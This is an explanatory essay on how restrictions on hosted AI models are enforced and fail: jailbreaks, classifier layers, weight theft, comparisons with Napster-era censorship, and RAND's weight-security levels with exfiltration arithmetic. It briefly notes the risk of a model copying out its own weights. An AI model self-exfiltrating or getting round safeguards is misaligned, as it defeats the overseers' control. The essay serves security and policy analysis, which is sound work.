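# Enforcing technical restrictions on deployed AI models, and what the concentration of model weights has to do with it

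## What a restriction on an AI model is and how it can fail

Companies that offer AI models to the public place restrictions on them. A restriction is any technical limit on what a deployed model does, for whom, or how much. For example, a chatbot may decline to help with a weapon, a filter may stop a request before the model can answer it, an account may have a weekly usage allowance, or a company may block sign-ups from certain countries.

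Restrictions need upkeep because people keep looking for ways around them, and how much upkeep is possible depends mostly on who holds copies of the model. If only the developer and a few cloud companies have copies, they can change the model or withdraw it for everyone at once, which nobody can do when thousands of people keep copies on their own machines. On 12 June 2026, a government order led Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers. Late that day, Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to cut off every user in every region, as LBC (2026) reported.

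### Weights, hosts and downloads

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the repeated adjustment of these weights over billions or trillions of examples. When the model gets an example wrong, an algorithm changes the weights so that the model performs better. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the result is a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can feed the model an input and compute its answer, which is called inference, without the training data or the developer's consent.

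The size of the file follows from one multiplication:

$$\text{file size in bytes} \approx \text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

Parameters are the weights plus some other learned numbers that go with them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the usual values in *Transformer Math 101* (2023): one byte per parameter if the developer stores each number in 8 bits, two bytes at 16 bits, four at 32. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, makes a convenient example. NVIDIA lists it at one trillion parameters, and the model card that the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces gives an 8-bit storage format. One trillion parameters at one byte each come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. (Only 32 billion of the parameters take part in producing any one piece of text. That saves computation but makes the file no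 smaller.)

Running the model takes more memory than storing it. EleutherAI's rule of thumb adds about 20% to the size of the weights, so Kimi K2 needs about 1.2 terabytes of fast chip memory, or fifteen chips with 80 gigabytes each. That is a large expense for an individual but a small one for a company. Compressing the weights reduces the memory needed. Raschka's *LLM Memory Calculator* gives their size in bytes as the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight, so a 4-bit copy takes up half a terabyte.

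A host is an organisation that holds a copy of a model's weights and runs the model for others. Users of a hosted model send requests over a network and get answers back, while the weights stay with the host. They send these requests through an app or an API, an interface that lets a customer's own software send them. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through apps, APIs and APIs that also permit fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), to downloadable weights and finally weights released with data and code and no conditions of use. The big step for enforcement is the one to downloadable weights. An open-weight model can also have hosts, but each host's limits apply only to its own customers, and anyone who dislikes them can run the model elsewhere.

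"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still alter it, which matters far more to whether a restriction survives.

### Where a restriction acts

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Much of what users experience as the model refusing comes from the system, so it helps to sort restrictions by where they act.

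Some restrictions are built into the model's weights through refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Others work outside the model, such as classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that check requests or answers and block those that look harmful. The host can also control who uses the model and how much, through identity checks, quotas and regional blocks. The remaining restrictions are written rules in terms of use, licences, contracts and statutes. These are not technical limits and stop nothing by themselves, but they give a host or a court grounds to act, and technical limits are often based on them. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, advises developers to turn a rule such as "users are not allowed to" carry out cyberattacks with the model into a requirement that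 the safeguards must prevent them from doing so.

Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5 for a set of programs that would break into a computer system by exploiting several flaws in a row. An ordinary usage policy already forbids this. Access to the model is also restricted. The person needs an account, and the account has a quota. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, several subscription plans let users spend up to half of their weekly limit on it during the first week. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Giving vetted users a less restricted model is called trusted access. The person in this example has not been vetted, so they can use only Fable 5.

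The request next goes through Anthropic's classifiers, which block clearly dangerous requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws, which could come from a defender as easily as an attacker. They also block a safety margin of probably harmless requests so that they miss fewer harmful ones. A request for a chain of exploits falls well within what they block, so the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. If the classifiers miss it, the request reaches Fable 5, which may still decline because of its refusal training. If that fails too, classifiers also check the model's output. Anthropic also keeps customer data for 30 days and reviews it for patterns of misuse, so a user who got an answer may still lose the account.

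So the refusal in the weights is one of the later defences for a hosted model. It is also the only one of these defences that someone gets when they download the weights.

### Enforcement as duration and cost

None of these layers is perfect. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it suspects no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its restrictions. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, but Anthropic still thought it likely that someone would eventually find one.

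Every restriction on a widely used model gets broken at some point, so a useful definition of "enforced" has to allow for some breaches. A restriction is enforced over a period if getting past it takes more money, time or skill than the people it is aimed at can or will spend, and if the host closes the breaches that do occur before they have done much harm. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* likewise focuses on estimating how much effort a malicious user needs to evade the safeguards, and how far that slows such users down. These estimates depend on the attacker. Because a filter that stops a teenager may only briefly delay a state intelligence service, the institute also wants developers to name the attackers they have in mind.

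The second part is about time, and a little arithmetic makes it concrete. Let $U$ be the average number of days from one repair until someone finds the next working bypass, and $R$ the average number of days from that discovery until the host has repaired it. The restriction is then open for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{R}{U + R}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a new bypass takes 60 days to find and 3 days to repair. The share is then about 5%. If bypasses take only 6 days to find and repairs still take 3, it rises to a third. $R$ starts when the attacker succeeds, and the host may not find out for weeks. Monitoring and rewards for people who report jailbreaks are therefore as much a part of enforcement as the filters are. The AI Security Institute has a separate category, maintenance safeguards, for whatever keeps the other safeguards effective over time. The formula is crude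 because it counts a narrow jailbreak that unblocks one harmless task the same as a universal one, so a restriction can be open half the time and still do its job if only trivial requests get through.

### Four ways a restriction ends

**Users get round a restriction faster than the host repairs it.** Bengio and colleagues call the contest between attackers and developers a "cat and mouse" game, and developers are at a structural disadvantage because they need specific examples of failure before they can train against them. Such examples are plentiful, and one crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. A single repair can still work well. The June 2026 order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and by 30 June Anthropic had a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99%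 of cases. That figure covers a known technique and gives little idea of how the classifier will do against the next one. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, and a host can't keep adding false alarms indefinitely without driving customers away.

**The wrong people get in.** Where two versions of a model differ mainly in their safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do, the restriction depends mostly on controlling who gets access. A borrowed password or a dishonest employee at a vetted partner is enough to defeat it, without anyone having to trick a classifier. Access controls can also be too coarse for the rule they enforce. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the June order, which was directed only at foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality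 in real time, so it could comply only by shutting everyone out.

**Someone steals or publishes the weights.** *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a host running the model can monitor use, limit request rates, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The host can do none of this with a downloaded copy, which also lacks the classifiers and account system because they are not part of the weights file. A licence may come with the copy, but Özcan and colleagues consider such terms hard to enforce, and cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it. The copy does keep the effects of refusal training, but fine-tuning can remove them. A restriction's tamper resistance is how well it survives deliberate changes to the weights, and researchers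 have so far struggled to make it high.

Publication is also irreversible. Download sites can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but determined ones will already have copies or find them elsewhere. The same openness has benefits that are hard to separate from this loss of control. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a list of five distinctive properties of open-weight models: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run locally, and the developer's inability to withdraw access or to monitor use. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines to keep patient records in the building relies on outsiders being unable to monitor its use.

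If a model's weights are stolen, or exfiltrated, the developer loses control of them just as if it had published them, but without having chosen to. The stolen model would also, on average, be more capable than the published ones. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak reassurance, since a victim might not notice a theft or might not disclose it.

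**Another model without the restriction reaches the same capability.** The restriction stays in force but no longer matters, because the people it was meant to stop can use the other model. When Anthropic checked the Amazon report, it found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. For the one flaw that Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit, every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, because its two newest models were off the market. The result also doesn't show that Fable 5's restrictions are pointless, since the flaws were minor and, by Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 can do things in this field that no other model can. Such a lead may not last long, as Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead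 of the best open-weight ones. Distillation, training one model on the answers of another, can shorten a lead further because it copies capability without access to the weights.

The host has much more control over some of these outcomes than others. While it runs the model, it can respond to bypasses and bad admissions by repairing classifiers, retraining refusals and tightening admission. It can prevent theft or decide against publication, but once a copy is outside, it can no longer control that copy. It has almost no control over other developers' models. It can make distillation harder by limiting what customers extract through its own service, but a rival can still train an equally capable model from scratch, without the restriction and without using anything from the host.

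## Few hosts of weights, many carriers of internet traffic

In the 1990s many people thought nobody would ever have the kind of control over the internet that a host now has over a model. They had good technical reasons, but most of those reasons don't apply to a hosted model.

### Why the internet looked uncontrollable

In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the US research institute RAND, studied how several hundred communications stations could keep communicating after an enemy attack. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964) compared three layouts. In a centralised network every station connects to one hub, so an enemy who destroys the hub cuts everybody off. A decentralised network links several hubs, so the enemy has to destroy a few of them. In a distributed network each station connects to several neighbours, like the knots in a fishing net, so it has no hub to attack.

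Baran counted a station as surviving only if it was intact and still connected to the largest surviving group. He simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations while varying the redundancy, which is roughly the number of links divided by the smallest number that would connect every station. A redundancy of about three was enough that even very heavy attacks cut off almost no stations beyond the ones they destroyed, although past a certain level of damage the network quickly broke into disconnected groups.

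To use all those links, Baran proposed splitting messages into standard blocks of perhaps 1,024 bits, each carrying its destination and return address. Each station stores a block briefly, then sends it along the best available link, judging by recent traffic. No central station directs the blocks, so the enemy has no control point to bomb. Engineers later called this technique packet switching, and the internet runs on it. A censor who blocks one route has the same problem as Baran's enemy, because the other routes still work.

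The internet's carriers also know little about what they carry. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that many functions can work completely and correctly only with the help of the programs at the two ends of a connection. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check every packet in transit, but the file may still be damaged when the first computer reads it from disk or the second one writes it. The receiving program therefore has to read the copy back, calculate a checksum (a short number that depends on the whole file) and compare it with the original's. With that check in place, making the network more reliable only reduces the number of retries.

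Their cautionary example was a network at MIT that checked packets on each hop but left them unprotected in the gateway computers between hops. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Programmers who had assumed the network was reliable had to compare the source files of an operating system with old printouts by hand.

Saltzer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to secrecy. If the network does the encrypting, users have to trust it with the keys, and their data is exposed on the receiving machine before it reaches the right program, so it is better for the two ends to encrypt. The carriers in between can then read the addresses but not the data, so they can't tell whether they are carrying a pirated song or a family photograph.

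The file-transfer example assumes that the people at both ends want what the system's designer wants. But when someone is enforcing a rule, they often both want to break it, since one wants to send the forbidden file and the other wants to receive it. Neither will run the check, and the network is poorly suited to run it for them.

John Gilmore, a co-founder of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, expressed the resulting optimism with the line "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." The earliest printed version that O'Toole found for *Quote* (2021) is in a September 1993 book by the critic Howard Rheingold. Rheingold later claimed that Gilmore had denied being the source, but he had no citation, and Gilmore took credit for the line in an interview, Giganews' *John Gilmore* (2007).

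In that interview Gilmore explained that he had first been talking about Usenet, a discussion system in which computers pass copies of messages to one another. If a site takes three feeds and one of them censors an article, the article still arrives through the other two. Gilmore compared this with Baran's work, which is similar except that Baran's network finds another path from the same sender rather than another copy. The difference matters a lot for AI models, because extra paths don't help if only one copy exists and its holder won't send it.

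### Napster and its successors

Napster soon tested this. Starting in 1999, it let people copy songs from each other's computers. The songs stayed on users' machines, but Napster's servers kept the index of who had what. Record companies sued, and a federal court ordered Napster to keep the companies' songs off the system.

Napster went offline on 2 July 2001 while it reworked its filter. *Judge orders Napster offline* (Harris, 2001) reported that its lawyers then told Judge Marilyn Hall Patel that it could block more than 99% of infringing files. She wanted 100%. Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?* puts the rate at 99.4% and quotes a Napster lawyer objecting that engineers never reach zero errors. An appeals court temporarily suspended her order but later upheld the shutdown in *A&M Records v. Napster* (Beezer, 2002). Napster filed for bankruptcy in June 2002.

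The court could demand perfect compliance because Napster's index could be switched off if the company fell short. Without the index, users could no longer find each other's files, although the songs were still on their hard drives. Other programmers had already built independent servers that worked like Napster's. These became popular after the shutdown, but they came under similar legal pressure and also declined.

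Grokster and Morpheus, two later file-sharing programs, worked without company-owned indexes. The Congressional Research Service's *File-Sharing Software and Copyright Infringement* (2005) describes both designs. Grokster's software picked some users' computers to act as temporary indexes for their neighbours, and the selection could change from one day to the next. Morpheus used an open technology called Gnutella, as did programs from several other companies. A Gnutella search passes from user to user until it finds a match or expires, and by then it may have reached more than 8,000 computers. According to the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd*, users of either program transferred files directly between their own computers.

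That court sided with the two companies. It found that if either one closed and turned off all its computers, its users could go on sharing with little or no interruption. The Congressional Research Service reports that the judge based the ruling on this difference from Napster. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the outcome in favor of the record and film companies. It held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting copyright infringement, even if the product also has lawful uses. Grokster closed later that year. The Gnutella network, however, kept growing, from an estimated 1.8 million computers in June 2005, the month of the ruling, to more than three million the following January.

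### What governments controlled anyway

Gilmore's line was still too optimistic, as several legal scholars pointed out. Jonathan Zittrain noted in *Internet Points of Control* (2003) that traffic passes through companies such as internet service providers, and that a government can give orders to any of them on its territory. He discussed a Pennsylvania law that let the state require providers to block child sexual abuse material wherever the website was. But enforcement at this level is crude. A federal court struck the law down in 2004, after providers trying to block about 400 sites had also blocked more than a million innocent ones, many of which shared an IP address with a target.

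*Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), by Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, opens with a case from 2000, in which a Paris court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said this was impossible, but experts told the court that the company could identify about 70% of French users from their network addresses. Yahoo also had assets in France. A few months later it banned most such items from its auctions everywhere. Goldsmith and Wu argue that governments rarely need to reach the individual user or the foreign publisher, because they can pressure the companies in between, including search engines and credit card firms. They also argue that a law can work well without stopping everyone if it makes the forbidden thing expensive or inconvenient enough.

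Later writers accepted the correction. *Censorship and Global Cyberculture* cites Goldsmith and Wu's many examples of successful censorship as evidence against Gilmore's view. In *Internet Censorship*, a Schneier on Security review of a 2008 book on state filtering that Zittrain co-edited, the security expert Bruce Schneier recalls that he believed Gilmore at the time.

The internet was controllable wherever traffic depended on a company that a court could find, but hard to control where users held their own copies and could exchange them without a company. Hosted models are an extreme case of dependence on a company.

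### The host sits at one end of every conversation

A request to a hosted model may take any route across the internet, encrypted all the way. Encryption keeps the request private from the carriers but gives the user very little power against the host. The host's machines must be able to read the request for the model to process it, and they then compute the answer piece by piece. In Saltzer and colleagues' terms, the host is one of the two ends. Unlike two music sharers, who could both ignore the rule, the host has the information and the motive to enforce it.

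The host can log the request, refuse it before the model starts, or stop the answer partway through. A user who disguises their location may get round a regional block, but the text of their request still passes through the same filter. Users who lose access to a hosted model keep only its old answers, whereas Napster users kept their songs when the index disappeared.

The host can still misjudge what it sees, and it can't control an answer after sending it, because the user can post the text anywhere. It also may not log everything, even though it can, because many business customers want it to promise to keep little or no data.

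Four companies sell access to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic offers it directly, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer it through their cloud services. Fewer than four may hold the weights, because a cloud company might pass requests to machines that Anthropic controls instead of running its own copy. There are certainly more than four physical copies, since one per company couldn't serve all the customers. By comparison, tens of thousands of separately run networks carry internet traffic.

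Fable 5 had only four sellers, Anthropic and three cloud providers, so the June 2026 order could take it away from every customer within a day. When the order ended, Anthropic planned to restore its own services first and the three clouds as soon as it could. Someone can turn the model on or off separately at each seller, and four sellers are few enough for a government to track.

### Why there are so few hosts

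Perhaps there are few hosts simply because AI needs enormous computing power and few companies have it. Ownership figures seem to support this. *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), an address to the European Parliament published by the US think tank Brookings, reports that three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity. That figure covers all cloud computing, including ordinary websites and databases, so it is only a rough guide to who owns AI chips.

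*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covers 500 AI systems. The United States had about 75% of their total performance and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the performance, up from 40% in 2019, and governments and universities owned most of the rest. These figures date from early 2025, and the dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total performance, so the exact shares could be well off, but the American lead is probably too large to be an accident of the sample.

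Computing power is concentrated, then. But running one copy of a model takes only a tiny part of it. Take the one-terabyte file of Kimi K2 again. NVIDIA's H200, a common AI chip (or accelerator) in data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Eight of them, which manufacturers sell together in a single server, have

$$8 \times 141 = 1128 \text{ gigabytes}$$

and so can hold all 1,000 gigabytes of it. For the 4-bit copy, which is half the size, four chips with 564 gigabytes between them will do.

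Both copies fit with little memory to spare. With EleutherAI's extra 20%, the host would need nine chips for the full file and five for the 4-bit copy. The memory left after loading the weights holds intermediate results for the conversations in progress, so a host with little left can serve fewer people at once or has to keep their conversations shorter. Halving the precision may also make the answers somewhat worse. A person who wants one private copy could tolerate these drawbacks.

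They wouldn't need to buy the chips either. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip rents for \$3 an hour:

| Set-up | Chips | Four hours | One year, running constantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-terabyte model, 4-bit copy | 4 | \$48 | about \$105,000 |
| One-terabyte model, 8-bit copy | 8 | \$96 | about \$210,000 |
| Model ten times as large, 8-bit copy | 80 | \$960 | about \$2.1 million |

The last row is included because the leading closed models may be much bigger than Kimi K2, and their developers generally don't publish their size. Thousands of companies and any government could still afford to run such a model. The renter also has to move the file onto the machines and get the software working, which takes some skill and a few more hours of rental.

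Big clouds have a real advantage in scale. Serving millions of people takes a great many chips, and so does a criminal's attempt to run thousands of copies at once. A large host can also process many users' requests together, which makes each answer cheaper. Scale helps explain why a few companies do most of the business, but not why only four sell Fable 5. Thousands of firms could afford the hardware, and any of them might sell the model too if it had the weights.

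Closed models have few hosts much more because their developers keep the weights to themselves than because the models are expensive to run. Open-weight models run on the same chips at the same prices, yet FriendliAI can host Kimi K2 without being one of the cloud giants, and anyone else with a server and a copy of the weights may host it too. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2, while Anthropic did not publish those of Fable 5.

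Brookings cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech in which closed models account for about 80% of AI usage and 96% of revenue. The real share of open models could be higher, because models on private machines are hard to count. Still, most use seems to go through companies that can refuse a request. Those companies have chosen not to publish their model weights, since anyone with the weights could run the models without the company being able to refuse.

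### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights under a noncommercial licence, and Meta decided case by case who would get them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

The link led to a download over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people downloading a file also send parts of it to others. The four models together had about 118 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, they took up about 235 gigabytes, which a good home connection could download in a day. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people who already had them could keep sharing them. Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run the smallest model on an ordinary laptop.

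Before the leak, people had to apply to Meta to use the LLaMA models, and Meta could refuse them. This put it in something like Napster's position, with a single company controlling access. After the leak, Meta could no longer choose who used the models, because removing one copy of the weights left all the others, as with an article on Usenet. We can learn a lot from the leak about how fast weights spread, but little about how much harm a stronger model would do, because LLaMA was a modest model even by the standards of 2023.

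Goldsmith and Wu's correction applies here too, up to a point. Governments can pressure download sites and the cloud companies that might run a leaked model. But model files are a harder target than music. A record company benefits from each download a filter stops, because people keep wanting new songs. Someone who wants a particular model needs to get it only once and can then use it offline for years. Blocking 99% of downloads of a dangerous model could still leave many copies with the people who tried hardest to get one.

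### One point of control is also one point of abuse

People who call AI "concentrated" may mean that few companies can develop a leading model, that few companies host it, or that few people decide what it does from day to day. Moonshot AI alone developed Kimi K2, yet anyone may host it. One company developed Fable 5, four sell access to it, and the customers choose its tasks. Enforcement depends mainly on how many companies host a model. Once a developer has published the weights, a government gains little from having only one developer to deal with. Millions of customers can instruct a hosted model without weakening enforcement much, as long as the host can overrule any of them, though in practice the host needs their money and will overrule them sparingly.

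One worry is that a host able to refuse help with a weapon could use the same control to block criticism of a government, read its customers' conversations or shut out a competitor's product. Brookings is mostly concerned with the commercial version of this risk. In its example, OpenAI changed the interfaces for GPT-3.5, an older model, and forced hundreds of dependent applications into costly migrations. The address calls for policies that prevent such bottlenecks and spread access to data, computing power and models.

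Governments make the problem worse, because the methods that Goldsmith and Wu describe work equally well for bad laws. If four companies can comply with a sensible order within a day, they can comply with a foolish or oppressive one just as fast. All four can also fail at the same time. Baran would have seen a hosted model as a centralised network with everyone connected to the hub, the layout he was trying to move away from.

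His remedy was to have many stations, but copying it has a price here. Suppose each host has a probability $p$ of losing the weights to a thief in a given year, independently of the others. With $n$ hosts, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 2%, the chance of at least one theft is about 8% with four hosts and 64% with fifty. The 2% is an assumption, and in reality hosts differ and share some weaknesses. An extra station made Baran's network more robust. An extra holder of secret weights also makes the service more robust against a breakdown, but it makes the secret less likely to last, because one theft is enough to end it permanently.

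Competition between companies that host different models helps protect customers from unfair refusals without giving more companies a copy of the same weights. A customer whom one company refuses unfairly can go to another, but so can a customer refused for good reason, unless the other company has a similar rule. So no arrangement both protects people from overbearing hosts and makes every restriction hard to evade.

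The objection seems strongest against concentrated hosting as the normal way to supply AI. If the same four companies hosted every useful model, they and their governments would have an alarming amount of power over what people could write, learn and build. The objection is weaker against keeping a few models closed because they can do unusual damage. Publishing their weights would free users from the host, but it would also permanently remove the only party able to stop the worst uses. Access to other models can also limit the harm from a host's mistakes. The June order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so customers who lost them could still use Anthropic's older models, a competitor's model, or an open-weight model on their own machines.

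## Keeping the weights from being copied

The host cannot control a stolen copy of the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that the thief could redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. A developer that wants its restrictions to last must therefore protect the weights first.

Thieves have a strong incentive to steal a model's weights, because they avoid the cost of training and pay only to run the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of \$78 million for GPT-4 and nearly \$200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Once such a model is trained, generating a thousand tokens (pieces of words) costs an estimated half a cent or less.

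### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Four of the groups are risks for any company: flaws in software, stolen passwords, weaknesses in the login system itself, and forgotten copies with poorer protection. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as exploiting bugs in machine-learning software or reconstructing a model from its answers. The other four are eavesdropping and getting into isolated networks; physical break-ins; tampering with suppliers; and bribing, blackmailing or planting employees.

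Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. Some are cheap. For example, an attacker can use a \$180 USB cable to control a computer remotely. Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weak security in another, because a thief needs only one route to the weights.

RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that each should be able to stop.

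| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | days | \$1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | 1 | weeks | \$10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | 10 | months | \$1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 | a year | \$10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | years | \$1 billion |

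The figures for SL3 describe an outside group. A disgruntled employee has much less money and help, but already has access.

A system that meets the definitions is only "likely" to stop most such attacks, and RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. If a company has a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

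RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but the requirements for the higher levels, SL4 and SL5, are much less certain. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### Which level the leading developers have reached

Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3. Others have made no public commitment on security.

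Anthropic gave more detail than most developers when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It described more than 100 security controls, including approval by two people for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. But the security standard it said it was meeting was aimed mainly at non-state attackers and did not cover sophisticated insiders.

Independent ratings are hard to find. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She added that nobody states this publicly. This is one person's estimate, but it fits the public commitments. If it is right, security for the leading models is below the level meant to stop standard state operations.

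METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template safety framework for developers to adapt. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) also requires SL3 before a company builds a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself or help non-experts make biological weapons. SL3 looks low for such a model, because states would want it too. METR warns that the measures in the template may be insufficient.

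In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but this doesn't commit either company to adopting it.

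### Fewer copies, fewer people

At SL2, a company keeps the weights on servers, not laptops, encrypts them, and logs who uses them. Researchers may still copy the weights to another internal server, so the security team has to search for stray copies. At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, on machines that aren't used for less secure work, and employees can't make another copy on their own. Several people, including a senior executive, have to approve a copy for a new data centre.

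RAND also suggests limiting how many people can access the weights. At SL3, no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them through a connection that limits output. The experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some said the weights can't be secure unless the total falls to the low tens, while others called a cut that deep unnecessary or unworkable.

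Authorising fewer people to copy the weights, and requiring two of them to approve each copy, could reduce the risk of theft. Suppose each authorised person has a 0.1% chance per year of deciding to steal the weights or losing control of their account. The chance that this happens to at least one person is about 10% with 100 authorised people and 2% with 20. If every copy needs two people's approval, it must happen to at least two of them, and the chance falls to about 0.5% and 0.02% respectively. These figures assume that the cases are independent, which is optimistic, because a spy agency that has recruited one employee will look for a second.

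Joint approval must also cover the software around the weights, or one person could change the code that enforces it. SL3 requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code. SL4 adds a delay of perhaps 24 hours, so that an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

People who use the weights rarely need to read them. RAND therefore wants even authorised staff to go through a hardened interface, a program that does a few narrow jobs and is hard to misuse for copying. For ordinary use, it accepts text and returns text. For fine-tuning, it can run data forward through the model and pass corrections back without revealing the weights. The interface needs careful design, because even one that returns only a single weight per request could let a thief's program copy the model by calling it a trillion times.

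Nearly all of RAND's experts were worried about insiders. They estimated that a capable attacker of the SL3 type would have a 60–80% chance of getting useful help through bribery at an average technology company with only basic security. At SL3, the company runs background checks on all employees and, every six months, screens those with access to the weights. It also trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study which found that in almost 40% of cases that ended in conviction, people had noticed something concerning before the arrest. That justifies a reporting system, but it suggests that colleagues see no warning signs in most cases.

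SL4 goes much further for people with direct access to the weights, with a programme comparable to the one the US military uses for nuclear weapons personnel. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting. At the top two tiers, the company interviews the employee and their referees and verifies the answers. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

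A model may also act as an insider and copy out its own weights, a risk that METR's template covers. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against this to overlap substantially with defences against states.

### Capping outgoing data

A thief who gets past all these controls still has to move the file. Thieves can carry it out on a drive, which is why the higher levels ban personal devices near the machines. If they send it over a network, the time this takes is

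$$t = \frac{8S}{r}$$

where $S$ is the file size in bytes, $r$ is the outgoing rate in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. One terabyte is $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, so at 10 gigabits per second it leaves in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A night watchman might not finish his coffee. At one megabit per second it takes about three months, and the security team has a fair chance of noticing.

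| Outgoing rate | One terabyte | 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days |
| 5% of a terabyte per year | 20 years | 2 years |

The right-hand column is safer for planning. Models still work decently at 4 bits per weight, so a thief can shrink the file before transferring it, and even part of a model might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises assuming that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also found that compression designed for theft can significantly shorten the transfer. A thief can compress the weights more than a host would because the thief can accept a file that takes days to unpack, while the host needs to use the weights quickly and constantly.

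At SL3, the cap applies only to researchers who run their own code on the weights. RAND suggests a total below 1% of the weights per year, but its example of a personal quota, one gigabyte a month, is looser. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to take out a terabyte, but fifty working together would need only 20 months, or two months for a 100-gigabyte version.

At SL4, the cap covers every connection and is perhaps 5% of the weights per year. Hardware enforces it, for example through a cable that can't carry data any faster, so even an intruder who controls all the software can't exceed it. For a one-terabyte model, 5% per year is about 13 kilobits per second, slower than a late-1990s home modem.

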